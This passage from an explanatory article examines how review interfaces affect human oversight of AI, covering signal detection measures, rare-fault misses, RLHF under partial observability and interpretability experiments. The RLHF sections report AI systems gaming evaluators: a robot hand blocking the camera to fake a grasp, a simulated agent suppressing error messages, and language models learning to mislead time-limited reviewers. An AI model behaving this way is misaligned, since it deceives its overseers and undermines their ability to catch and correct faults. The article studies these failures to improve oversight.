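# Simple interfaces and hidden failures in the human review and auditing of AI systems

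## What a review screen shows, and how to tell whether it helps

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist checks the regions that a diagnostic program has marked on a scan, and a programmer approves or refuses the next command of a coding agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that many fields now treat it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

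Reviewers rarely see all of an AI system's behaviour. They work through a review interface, which means everything they are shown of that behaviour and every response they can give. The available responses matter as much as the information, because a reviewer with a complete log but only a "Continue" button can't act on a problem they find.

Showing reviewers everything is often unworkable, since nobody can read thousands of log lines for every task. So designers simplify, and what they leave out may include the failure the reviewer is there to find. Researchers have begun to test whether particular simplifications help or hurt in working products, such as in the permission prompts of a coding agent.

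*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a reviewer needs to be effective. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and it counts a person as effective if and only if four conditions hold. The person has causal power, meaning that some action available to them would avert the harm. They have epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would help. They have self-control, so they can choose that action and carry it through, which a bored or exhausted person may fail to do. And they have fitting intentions, that is, they want to reduce the risk.

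What a screen displays mainly affects epistemic access, and its buttons mainly affect causal power, but design can affect the other two conditions too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a bad output pass for fear of having no good explanation for overriding it. The conditions come in degrees, and the definition deliberately leaves open how much knowledge is "sufficient", so someone has to measure whether a one-paragraph summary gives enough access to an agent's work.

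### Four ways to simplify

A designer can show fewer items. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that sets aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, so that the reviewer has time to read the rest properly. This helps as long as the tool correctly identifies the obvious cases. If it labels a biased evaluation "fair", even a careful reviewer will never see it. A single camera angle or a short list of examples carries the same risk.

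Another option is to combine many items into one number, such as a pass rate or an average rating. A 95% pass rate doesn't distinguish a system that fails on one request in twenty at random from one that fails on every request in a language that makes up a twentieth of the total. But a number can also reveal problems that, as Gaube and colleagues point out, appear only in aggregate. For example, a reviewer who reads hiring decisions one at a time may find each defensible and never notice that the system turns down one group more often than another.

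The most natural way to simplify an agent's trace, the record of its plan, actions and stated reasons, is to summarise it in words. The writer of the summary, human or machine, decides what matters. If the writer did not recognise a step as a failure, the summary will probably omit it or describe it as routine. When a summary does not mention an event, such as the deletion of a file, the reader also cannot tell whether it never happened or the writer left it out.

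Finally, a designer can limit the reviewer's responses. Many screens offer "approve" and "reject", with no way to say "unsure", ask a question or take an answer back. The most extreme limits are what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody considers. But the same paper also reports research in which a restriction made people and a program together more accurate on certain tasks. The program proposed a set of answers that contained the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability, and people could choose only from that set.

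According to Gaube and colleagues, a human monitor must have the relevant cue available, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Cutting a display down can only reduce the available cues, but a narrower view can still help because the remaining cues may be easier to notice, and a good label may make them easier to interpret. The net effect depends on whether the display still shows the cue for the failure in question, so general claims that simple interfaces are better or worse are hard to defend.

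### Ease, confidence and detection

When people say that a review screen works well, they mix up three different measurements. Usability covers the time and effort a review takes and how satisfied the reviewer is with it. Detection is how many of the real failures the reviewer catches. Confidence is how sure the reviewer feels. A new screen can improve one of these and worsen another.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The frustration matters because a demoralised reviewer will not stay attentive for long. But we can't tell from participants' impressions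 of the method how many grading errors they caught.

A review screen can score well on one measure and badly on another. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to partly counter the influence of the machine's answer on their judgement, but that people accept such systems less readily. That design would score worse on a satisfaction survey, but might score better on a count of caught errors.

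The direct way to tell whether a review screen helps is to count how many erroneous outputs reviewers detect and override when they use it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists detecting and overriding such outputs among the measures of effective oversight, and suggests studies that compare support interfaces. Such studies cost money. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes the choice regulators face between checklists, which are simple but possibly ineffective, and empirical tests, which take far more resources.

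A test also requires the researchers to know which outputs were faulty, either because they planted the faults or because an independent check established them. This is fairly straightforward for wrong diagnoses, but to identify unfair decisions the researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. A reviewer who applies a different standard will appear to make mistakes.

### Telling a weaker eye from a higher bar

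If reviewers catch fewer faults after a review screen changes, they may have become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, or they may tell them apart as well as before but be less willing to report a fault. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions on uncertain evidence, separates these two explanations. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose studying oversight with this framework. They treat both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors to detect, and ask whether any given feature of the task, the system or the person changes the reviewer's sensitivity to errors or readiness to report them.

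The calculation starts from two proportions. The detection rate H (for "hits") is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

The theory then assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is. Sound outputs produce impressions that scatter in a bell curve around a low value. Faulty outputs produce a second bell curve of the same width around a higher value, and the two overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a certain point. Two formulas recover this hidden picture from H and F:

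d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When it is zero, the reviewer is guessing. The threshold c is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before objecting. It is zero when the cut-off lies midway between the curves and positive when the reviewer needs more evidence than that. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas and methods for calculating d′ and c.

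An invented example shows why the separation is useful. An AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are faulty. One group of reviewers works from the full record and another from a summary.

| Invented example | Full record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs caught (of 20) | 16 | 10 |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged (of 980) | 98 | 20 |
| Detection rate H | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.02 |
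| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| Threshold c | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| Share of all judgements that were right | 89.8% | 97.0% |

For the full record, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. For the summary, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05, so d′ is 2.05 and c is 1.02. The reviewers with the summary could tell faulty outputs from sound ones almost as well as those with the full record, but they were much less ready to object. If they had flagged a tenth of the sound outputs, as the others did, with the same sensitivity, they would have caught 15 or 16 of the 20 faults.

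With a different summary, also invented, reviewers catch 10 faults and still wrongly flag 98 sound outputs. The detection rate is again 0.50, but d′ has dropped to 1.28 because this summary leaves out evidence that reviewers were using. Clearer instructions or a lower penalty for false alarms could correct the threshold in the first case, but here they would mostly add false alarms. The remedy here is to put the evidence back.

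The accuracy figures in the bottom row of the table can mislead. The summary group was right far more often overall but missed more than twice as many faults, and a reviewer who approved all 1,000 outputs unread would have scored 98%. Users of the full record caught six more faults but raised 78 more false alarms, or 13 for each additional fault. Which screen is better depends on how much harm a missed fault does. The summary is better if the harm is a slightly clumsy email, but 13 unnecessary checks are worth doing to prevent a leaked password.

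The method has limits. In a study with only twenty faults, chance can easily look like a difference in sensitivity. If the first group had caught 14 faults instead of 16, its d′ would have been 1.81. The formulas also assume two bell curves of equal width. A failure that leaves no mark on the display fits that assumption badly, because it gives the reviewer the same impression as a sound output and no threshold can separate the two.

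### Why reviewers miss rare failures

In the invented example, 2% of outputs were faulty. Such rarity affects reviewers even when the screen stays the same. The best evidence comes from visual search, the study of how people find a target among distractors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

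In a leading explanation, searchers decide how much evidence is enough to call something a target and how long to keep looking. As targets become rare, they require more evidence and give up sooner.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with few targets and one with targets in about half the trials. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals' thresholds shifted about as much as novices'. The 1.80 may be an overestimate, though the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly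 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

It is less certain how far this applies to people who review AI systems. The threshold rose more in studies that told searchers after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, searchers are told almost every time that there was nothing to find, so they learn to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI outputs often get no such feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues note that the opposite happens in some sorting tasks without feedback. As real cases become rarer, people broaden the category and start to flag borderline ones. Reading an agent's log also differs from scanning an X-ray. It is reasonable to expect that reviewers will tend to under-report rare faults, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each task.

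Any particular failure mode is rarer than failures as a whole, which makes it harder to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items, 30 of which turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who catches most of an AI system's common mistakes may likewise miss most of its rare ones.

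The effect is hard to eliminate, but design can reduce it somewhat. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) traced many of the misses to hasty responses, which people caught when they could go back and correct their last answer. That is a reason to include an undo option in review screens. Caruso and colleagues also describe studies in which a short run of trials with many targets and full feedback made searchers more willing to report targets once they were rare again. An AI developer could try the same with batches of planted faults.

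Showing fewer items can help here too. If a filter passes on 100 of the 1,000 outputs in the example, including 18 of the 20 faults, the reviewer finds a fault in nearly one case out of five and has reason to stay alert. But the reviewer will never see the two faults that the filter dropped.

### Overreliance, automation bias and calibration

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. It is a countable outcome. In the invented example, reviewers with the full record accepted wrong outputs 4 times, and those with the summary did so 10 times. The opposite mistake is rejecting a sound output. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) uses the term "warranted trust" for the state between these mistakes, in which people judge adequately when to rely on a system and when to reject its output.

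Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without looking for contrary evidence, is one cause of overreliance and the only psychological bias that the AI Act mentions by name. Sterz and colleagues explain why it is especially likely when a system works reliably. The better a system performs, the more sensible it is for a busy person to attend to something else, and people grow careless after a long run without bad consequences. But a reviewer can over-rely on a system without any such bias. Someone can read every word of a summary, look hard for trouble and still approve a faulty output because the summary omitted the fault, and telling that person to be more critical will help very little.

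Calibration is how closely a reviewer's confidence matches how often the reviewer is right. A reviewer who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred judgements but is right about only seventy is overconfident. When reviewers are well calibrated, an organisation can use their confidence to decide which judgements to check again. But well-calibrated reviewers can still miss many faults. The reviewers with the summary approved 970 outputs, of which 960 were sound. If they had felt 99% sure of every approval, their confidence would have matched their accuracy almost exactly, even though they missed half of the faults.

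## A robot hand judged through one camera

In the invented example, the reviewers' decisions did not change the system they were judging, but developers train many AI systems on people's judgments. This training strengthens whatever reviewers approve, so a fault they overlook can become more common. A well-known early case involved a simulated robot hand.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's judgments of short video clips. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. A blog post on *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that the evaluators saw the scene from only one angle, so they could not distinguish a hand holding the object from a hand in front of it. Training made that position more frequent because evaluators preferred clips that showed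 it, so the robot needed no intention to deceive them.

OpenAI describes the case in only a few sentences and doesn't report how often evaluators were fooled. The case illustrates a mechanism, but showing how strong that mechanism is requires other work.

### How comparisons become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a high reward. For many tasks, the reward is hard to write as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second program to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. The paper presents the method behind the robot hand, but not the hand itself. Developers now use versions of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

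Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy, which is the rule that picks the robot's next action, controls the robot. A standard algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The program selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. A neural network called the reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the answers collected so far.

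Contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. About 900 answers, collected in less than an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips.

The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If these numbers add up to R1 for the first clip and R2 for the second, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

P(first preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

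Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The program fits the model by inferring the totals from people's answers. If people choose the first clip nine times out of ten, the best fit puts R1 about 2.2 points above R2. This figure leaves out an allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random mistakes.

Suppose one clip shows a real grasp, the other shows a hand in front of the object, and the two look identical. People will choose each about half the time, so the best-fitting reward model gives both clips the same total reward. Giving the model data that people can't see, such as the exact position of the fingers, doesn't help, because people's answers don't vary with that data.

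Christiano and colleagues knew that feedback could cover only visible events, so they told contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The usual versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The researchers removed that penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque. Anyone who wanted to limit strain on a real robot's motors would have to penalise large torques some other way.

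The program discarded every answer given with the "can't tell" button, so an evaluator who suspected that the hand was empty could not use that button to lower the clip's reward.

### What evaluators believe about the part they cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The world passes through a sequence of states, written s. Each sequence has a true return G(s), its total reward according to what the evaluator wants. The evaluator sees only the observations O(s), and different sequences can produce the same observations. This condition is called partial observability.

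Evaluators fill the gap with beliefs. B(s′ | o) is the probability that an evaluator who has seen o gives to the sequence s′. To that evaluator, a sequence seems to be worth the average of the true returns, weighted by belief:

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

A policy's true value, J, is the average of G over the sequences it produces, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the same sequences. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF favours the policies with the highest apparent value if a given state always looks the same and there are unlimited comparisons. The proof assumes that people choose between expected returns according to the probability formula above. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

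In an invented example, a grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. Whenever the hand covers the object, the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance of a grasp. An honest policy grasps the object 60% of the time and visibly misses otherwise. A blocking policy always covers the object and never grasps it. A displaying policy grasps the object and then swings it towards the camera to prove it. The extra movement makes it drop some objects, so it succeeds only 55% of the time, but the evaluator is certain of every success.

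| Invented example | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Blocking policy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Displaying policy | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The honest policy earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, because the evaluator slightly doubts even its real grasps. The blocking policy never picks anything up, but training would select it because it earns 0.9 every time. If blocking were impossible, training would select the displaying policy, which earns 0.01 more than the honest one but actually performs 0.05 worse.

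Lang and colleagues define a failure for each of these cases. Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, here the honest one, which has the highest true value of the three. A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it more, on average, than the reference and its apparent value is higher. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate it less than the reference but its true value is lower. An overjustifying policy gives up real performance to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

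The displaying policy shows overjustification. The blocking policy shows deceptive inflation and, strictly by the definitions, overjustification as well, because the average underestimate falls from 0.06 to 0 and the true value also falls. One of the paper's experiments also produces a policy with both labels, though overjustification is an odd label for a policy that reveals nothing. By the main theorem, a policy chosen by RLHF must show at least one of the two failures if it is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look best to the evaluator.

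A more suspicious evaluator would still rank the blocking policy above the honest one. If the evaluator gave the covered view only a 0.2 chance of being a grasp, the honest policy would earn 0.12 and the blocking policy 0.20. Both produce the same view, and the blocking policy produces it more often, so no amount of doubt about that view can reverse their order. But the displaying policy would still earn 0.55, which would now be the highest score. The evaluator's suspicion would make it worthwhile to show proof of a grasp, and the robot would end up grasping objects 55% of the time rather than never.

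Lang and colleagues found that suspicion had a similar effect in simulations where an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. When the simulated evaluator trusted silent logs too much, training selected the agent that hid its errors. In another task, a successful installation left no message by default, and an evaluator who distrusted silence pushed the agent towards long logs the evaluator did not want to read.

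### Language models and hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people judge a language model less accurately after it is trained with RLHF. In one task the model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other it wrote a short Python program. The researchers could check the story answers against those that several people had agreed on without a time limit, and the programs against about 34 tests per problem.

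They trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other was trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare the outputs of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the model was instead rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

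Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit.

Wen and colleagues report how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs. Subtracting that share from 100% gives the detection rate.

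| Training reward | Wrong outputs caught, before → after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after RLHF | Change in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Questions, ChatbotArena | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

Evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. The detection rates are a fair comparison because they cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

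Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the drop. The outputs had changed. Before RLHF, a wrong answer often came with an argument that contradicted itself or quoted something irrelevant. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluator wrote. In one example, the later program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but the earlier program was the one that failed the evaluator's first test.

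The remaining errors were concentrated where evaluators did not look. The robot hand case was similar, except that its evaluators relied on a camera rather than a few simple tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for actual correctness, its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the problem.

### A dispute over missing text

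Some later work builds on these results. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that a model trained on a flawed reward can jump suddenly to a persuasive style rather than move gradually towards the intended one. It treats the gap between approval and correctness in Wen and colleagues' figures as an example of such a jump, but adds no new human evaluations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a related failure, uncritical agreement with users, and derives conditions under which preference data biases the reward and then the trained model's behaviour.

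Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since made serious criticisms of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the question-answering reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The model in training received only the opening of each story, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of these openings did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the critics reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

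Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the ChatbotArena-style reward, the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that made the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they gave the newer model the shortened text, accuracy barely improved, but it did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the original decline also depended on something else in the set-up.

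The critics found a milder version of the fault in the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model's answers were limited to 384 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why people found the later programs hard to read.

The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the story on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either, and that many developers shorten their training texts. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned this choice and presented its training as standard practice.

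The critics' argument that the experiment was atypical is the more convincing one. A competent developer would try to give a reward model the text it needs, so the table can't be used to estimate how much detection rates fall in commercial RLHF. But the critics did not rerun the human evaluations or repeat the programming experiment, and the fall in detection remains a measurement of how people judged those particular models. Their repair also fits Lang and colleagues' theory, because training improved the appearance of the answers until the reward model had the full text it needed to judge correctness, and then improved the answers themselves.

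Both sides accept that training on human approval can encourage misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues add that this has already happened in commercial products trained on feedback from users, a different group from paid evaluators. User ratings were also one training signal in the GPT-4o update covered in a later section.

### Better views and models of belief

OpenAI fixed the robot hand by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators judge depth. A second camera at the side could also help them do this. In the invented example, a view that showed every empty hand would reduce the blocking policy's apparent value to 0 and raise the honest policy's to 0.60.

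Adding a second camera works against the trick that designers already know about, but training may find another. Suppose that some other movement looks like a grasp from both cameras 70% of the time, and that evaluators now give anything that looks like a grasp from both cameras a 0.95 chance of being real. The fake movement earns 0.67 and the honest policy earns 0.57, so training selects the fake. Any new view has to expose whatever behaviour training finds next, and designers may not know what that behaviour is until it appears.

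Reviewers also need time to use any extra information. Wen and colleagues' readers had the whole story on screen, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. They had only three minutes, so another document would not have helped them.

Because full checks take more resources, Lang and colleagues mention mixing them with partial ones. In the example with one camera and only the honest and blocking policies, suppose that the reward is a simple average and that a share q of attempts gets a full inspection. The blocking policy then earns 0.9 × (1 − q), and the honest policy earns 0.54 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q. The honest policy earns more once q exceeds 0.375. If only one attempt in ten is fully inspected, the blocking policy still earns more, at 0.81 to 0.55.

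Another approach leaves the evaluators' view unchanged and corrects for it mathematically. If developers know what evaluators believe about the hidden part, they can look for a reward that explains the evaluators' choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator on four versions of their software tasks. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three, though the team attributes one of those successes to luck.

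The failure came from an ambiguity that more comparisons can't remove. In the robot example, let g be the value of a grasp and b the value of blocking, with a visible miss worth 0. From the evaluator's choices, a developer can learn only that 0.9g + 0.1b = 0.9. The intended values, g = 1 and b = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do g = 0 and b = 9, which would make blocking the robot's best action. Even a developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs perfectly could not tell from the choices alone which values were intended. A second kind of view would resolve the ambiguity if the evaluator gave a different chance of a grasp there, say 0.2, because the developer would then have two equations for the two unknowns. Modelling evaluators' beliefs therefore works best when there is some variety in what they see.

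*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the approach further. For cases where the person understands everything on the screen but can't see the rest, it suggests training the reward model on the same restricted view. The reward model then can't learn to associate the person's approval with events the person couldn't see.

All these corrections need a reasonably accurate account of what evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in that account cause only small errors in the inferred values, if no ambiguity remains. But beliefs can change, and *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different ideas of an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Two groups of evaluators could therefore watch the same clips and need different corrections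 because they had been briefed differently.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which evaluators judge an action after seeing its simulated consequences. For the robot, the clip would continue until the arm lifts, when an ungrasped object would stay on the table. The evaluator would have to guess much less, but the simulation must get the consequences right and run long enough to show the failure.

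## Laboratory tests of displays that reveal more or ask more

The evaluators of the robot hand could not see the gap between the hand and the object. People also miss faults even when all the evidence is on the screen. Two sets of experiments tested how the display affects this. In one, researchers showed some people how a model reached its answer and hid this from others. In the other, some people had to do extra work before they could take an AI's advice.

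### Apartment prices with visible or hidden weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, and gave them a model's estimate as help. The model was a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its simpler version used two inputs:

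price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The longer version kept these weights and added six more, for inputs such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. The two versions gave the same rounded estimate for every apartment but one. Everyone could read all eight facts about each apartment, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the screen presented the model.

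The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of four groups of about 250 saw either the two-input or the eight-input model, with its weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group of 252 had no model. Participants practiced on ten apartments with the real prices revealed, then judged twelve more without feedback. For each of the twelve, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the selling price.

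People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's output most accurately, while those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

Understanding the short formula did not make people follow it more. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were as far from the model's as the estimates of people who had the hidden eight-input model. People with a model made more accurate estimates than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's answers. Those who saw the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

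The researchers included two final apartments whose odd layouts made the model price them far too high. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-input model priced at about $1.2 million. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. A participant who noticed the odd layout could correct the mistake by estimating well below the model. In the version of the paper published in 2021, this counts as detecting a mistake even if the participant doesn't know why the model went wrong.

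For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights corrected the model's price less than people who couldn't. For the real two-bathroom apartment, the planned comparison showed no significant difference, although a later analysis found larger pricing errors among people who saw the weights. All four groups with a model priced both apartments higher than the group without one.

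Visible weights had a small effect in this experiment. The reported variances imply a gap of about $37,000 on the three-bathroom apartment, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The same calculation gives somewhat larger gaps in two of the three follow-up experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Change from the first experiment | How much less people corrected the model when they saw its weights |
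|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US homes | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they heard of the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-input model only, and no guessing of its output | 0.37 and 0.35 (two unusual apartments) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, plus a warning on unusual apartments | No significant difference |

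### Was it information overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations for why visible weights did harm. One was information overload, in which a screen full of numbers leaves people less attention for the apartment itself, so they overlook its strange layout. The other was anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has already seen.

Anchoring was plausible because, in the first two experiments, people's guesses at the model's output stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. People who knew the formula guessed, correctly, that it would give a high price. Those who didn't know it wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, which may have given them a better starting point for their own estimates.

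In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before learning there would be a model. They then saw its predictions next to their own estimates, and the harm from visible weights disappeared. This result fits both explanations, because these people had studied each apartment without distraction and had their own estimates as anchors.

The fourth experiment did not ask participants to guess the model's output. The harm returned, so guessing can't have been its only cause. The researchers also showed half the participants a red message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. With this message, people moved further from the model's inflated prices, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

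Overload is a reasonable explanation for these results, but eight weights should overwhelm people more than two, and the number of inputs made no significant difference to how far people corrected the three-bathroom price. Two weights and a constant are not much to read. Perhaps the formula instead served as a justification, since a high price looks more reasonable next to a figure of $350,000 per bathroom. Before their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had considered that people might follow a model more if they understood how it made its predictions. The red message could have weakened either effect. An experiment could distinguish overload from justification by tracking where people look, or by filling the screen with an equal quantity of irrelevant numbers.

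The message appeared only on apartments that the researchers knew to be odd. It may have made people better at telling good predictions from bad ones, or it may have made them more willing to depart from any prediction that carried a warning. To distinguish these explanations, a test would need to put the same message on some ordinary apartments. A working product would also need a program to find the unusual cases, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. Reviewers might then take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong, similar to how Lang and colleagues' simulated evaluator placed too much trust in logs that showed no errors.

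Visible weights did help the researchers look for the model's weak points before anyone used it. They designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. But the same weights made participants worse at judging a particular apartment. Auditors looking for weak points and reviewers judging individual cases may therefore need different screens.

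### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, began from the idea that people seldom examine each explanation an AI system gives and instead rely on their general opinion of how good the system is. If so, a better explanation will not help much, because few people will read it closely. The researchers borrowed a technique from medicine called cognitive forcing, which adds a step at the moment of decision to interrupt quick judgment, such as a checklist or a deliberate pause before a diagnosis.

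For each meal, participants looked at a photograph, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for three-quarters of the meals. When the advice was wrong, the AI had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so participants could notice the error by comparing the photograph with the AI's list of recognised ingredients.

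The experiment compared six designs:

- **No AI:** people saw only the photograph and the two lists.
- **Explanation:** the AI's suggestions appeared at once, with estimates of carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity.
- **Uncertainty:** this was the same display, but it also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was unsure.
- **On demand:** people had to click a button to see the suggestions and explanation.
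- **Update:** people answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
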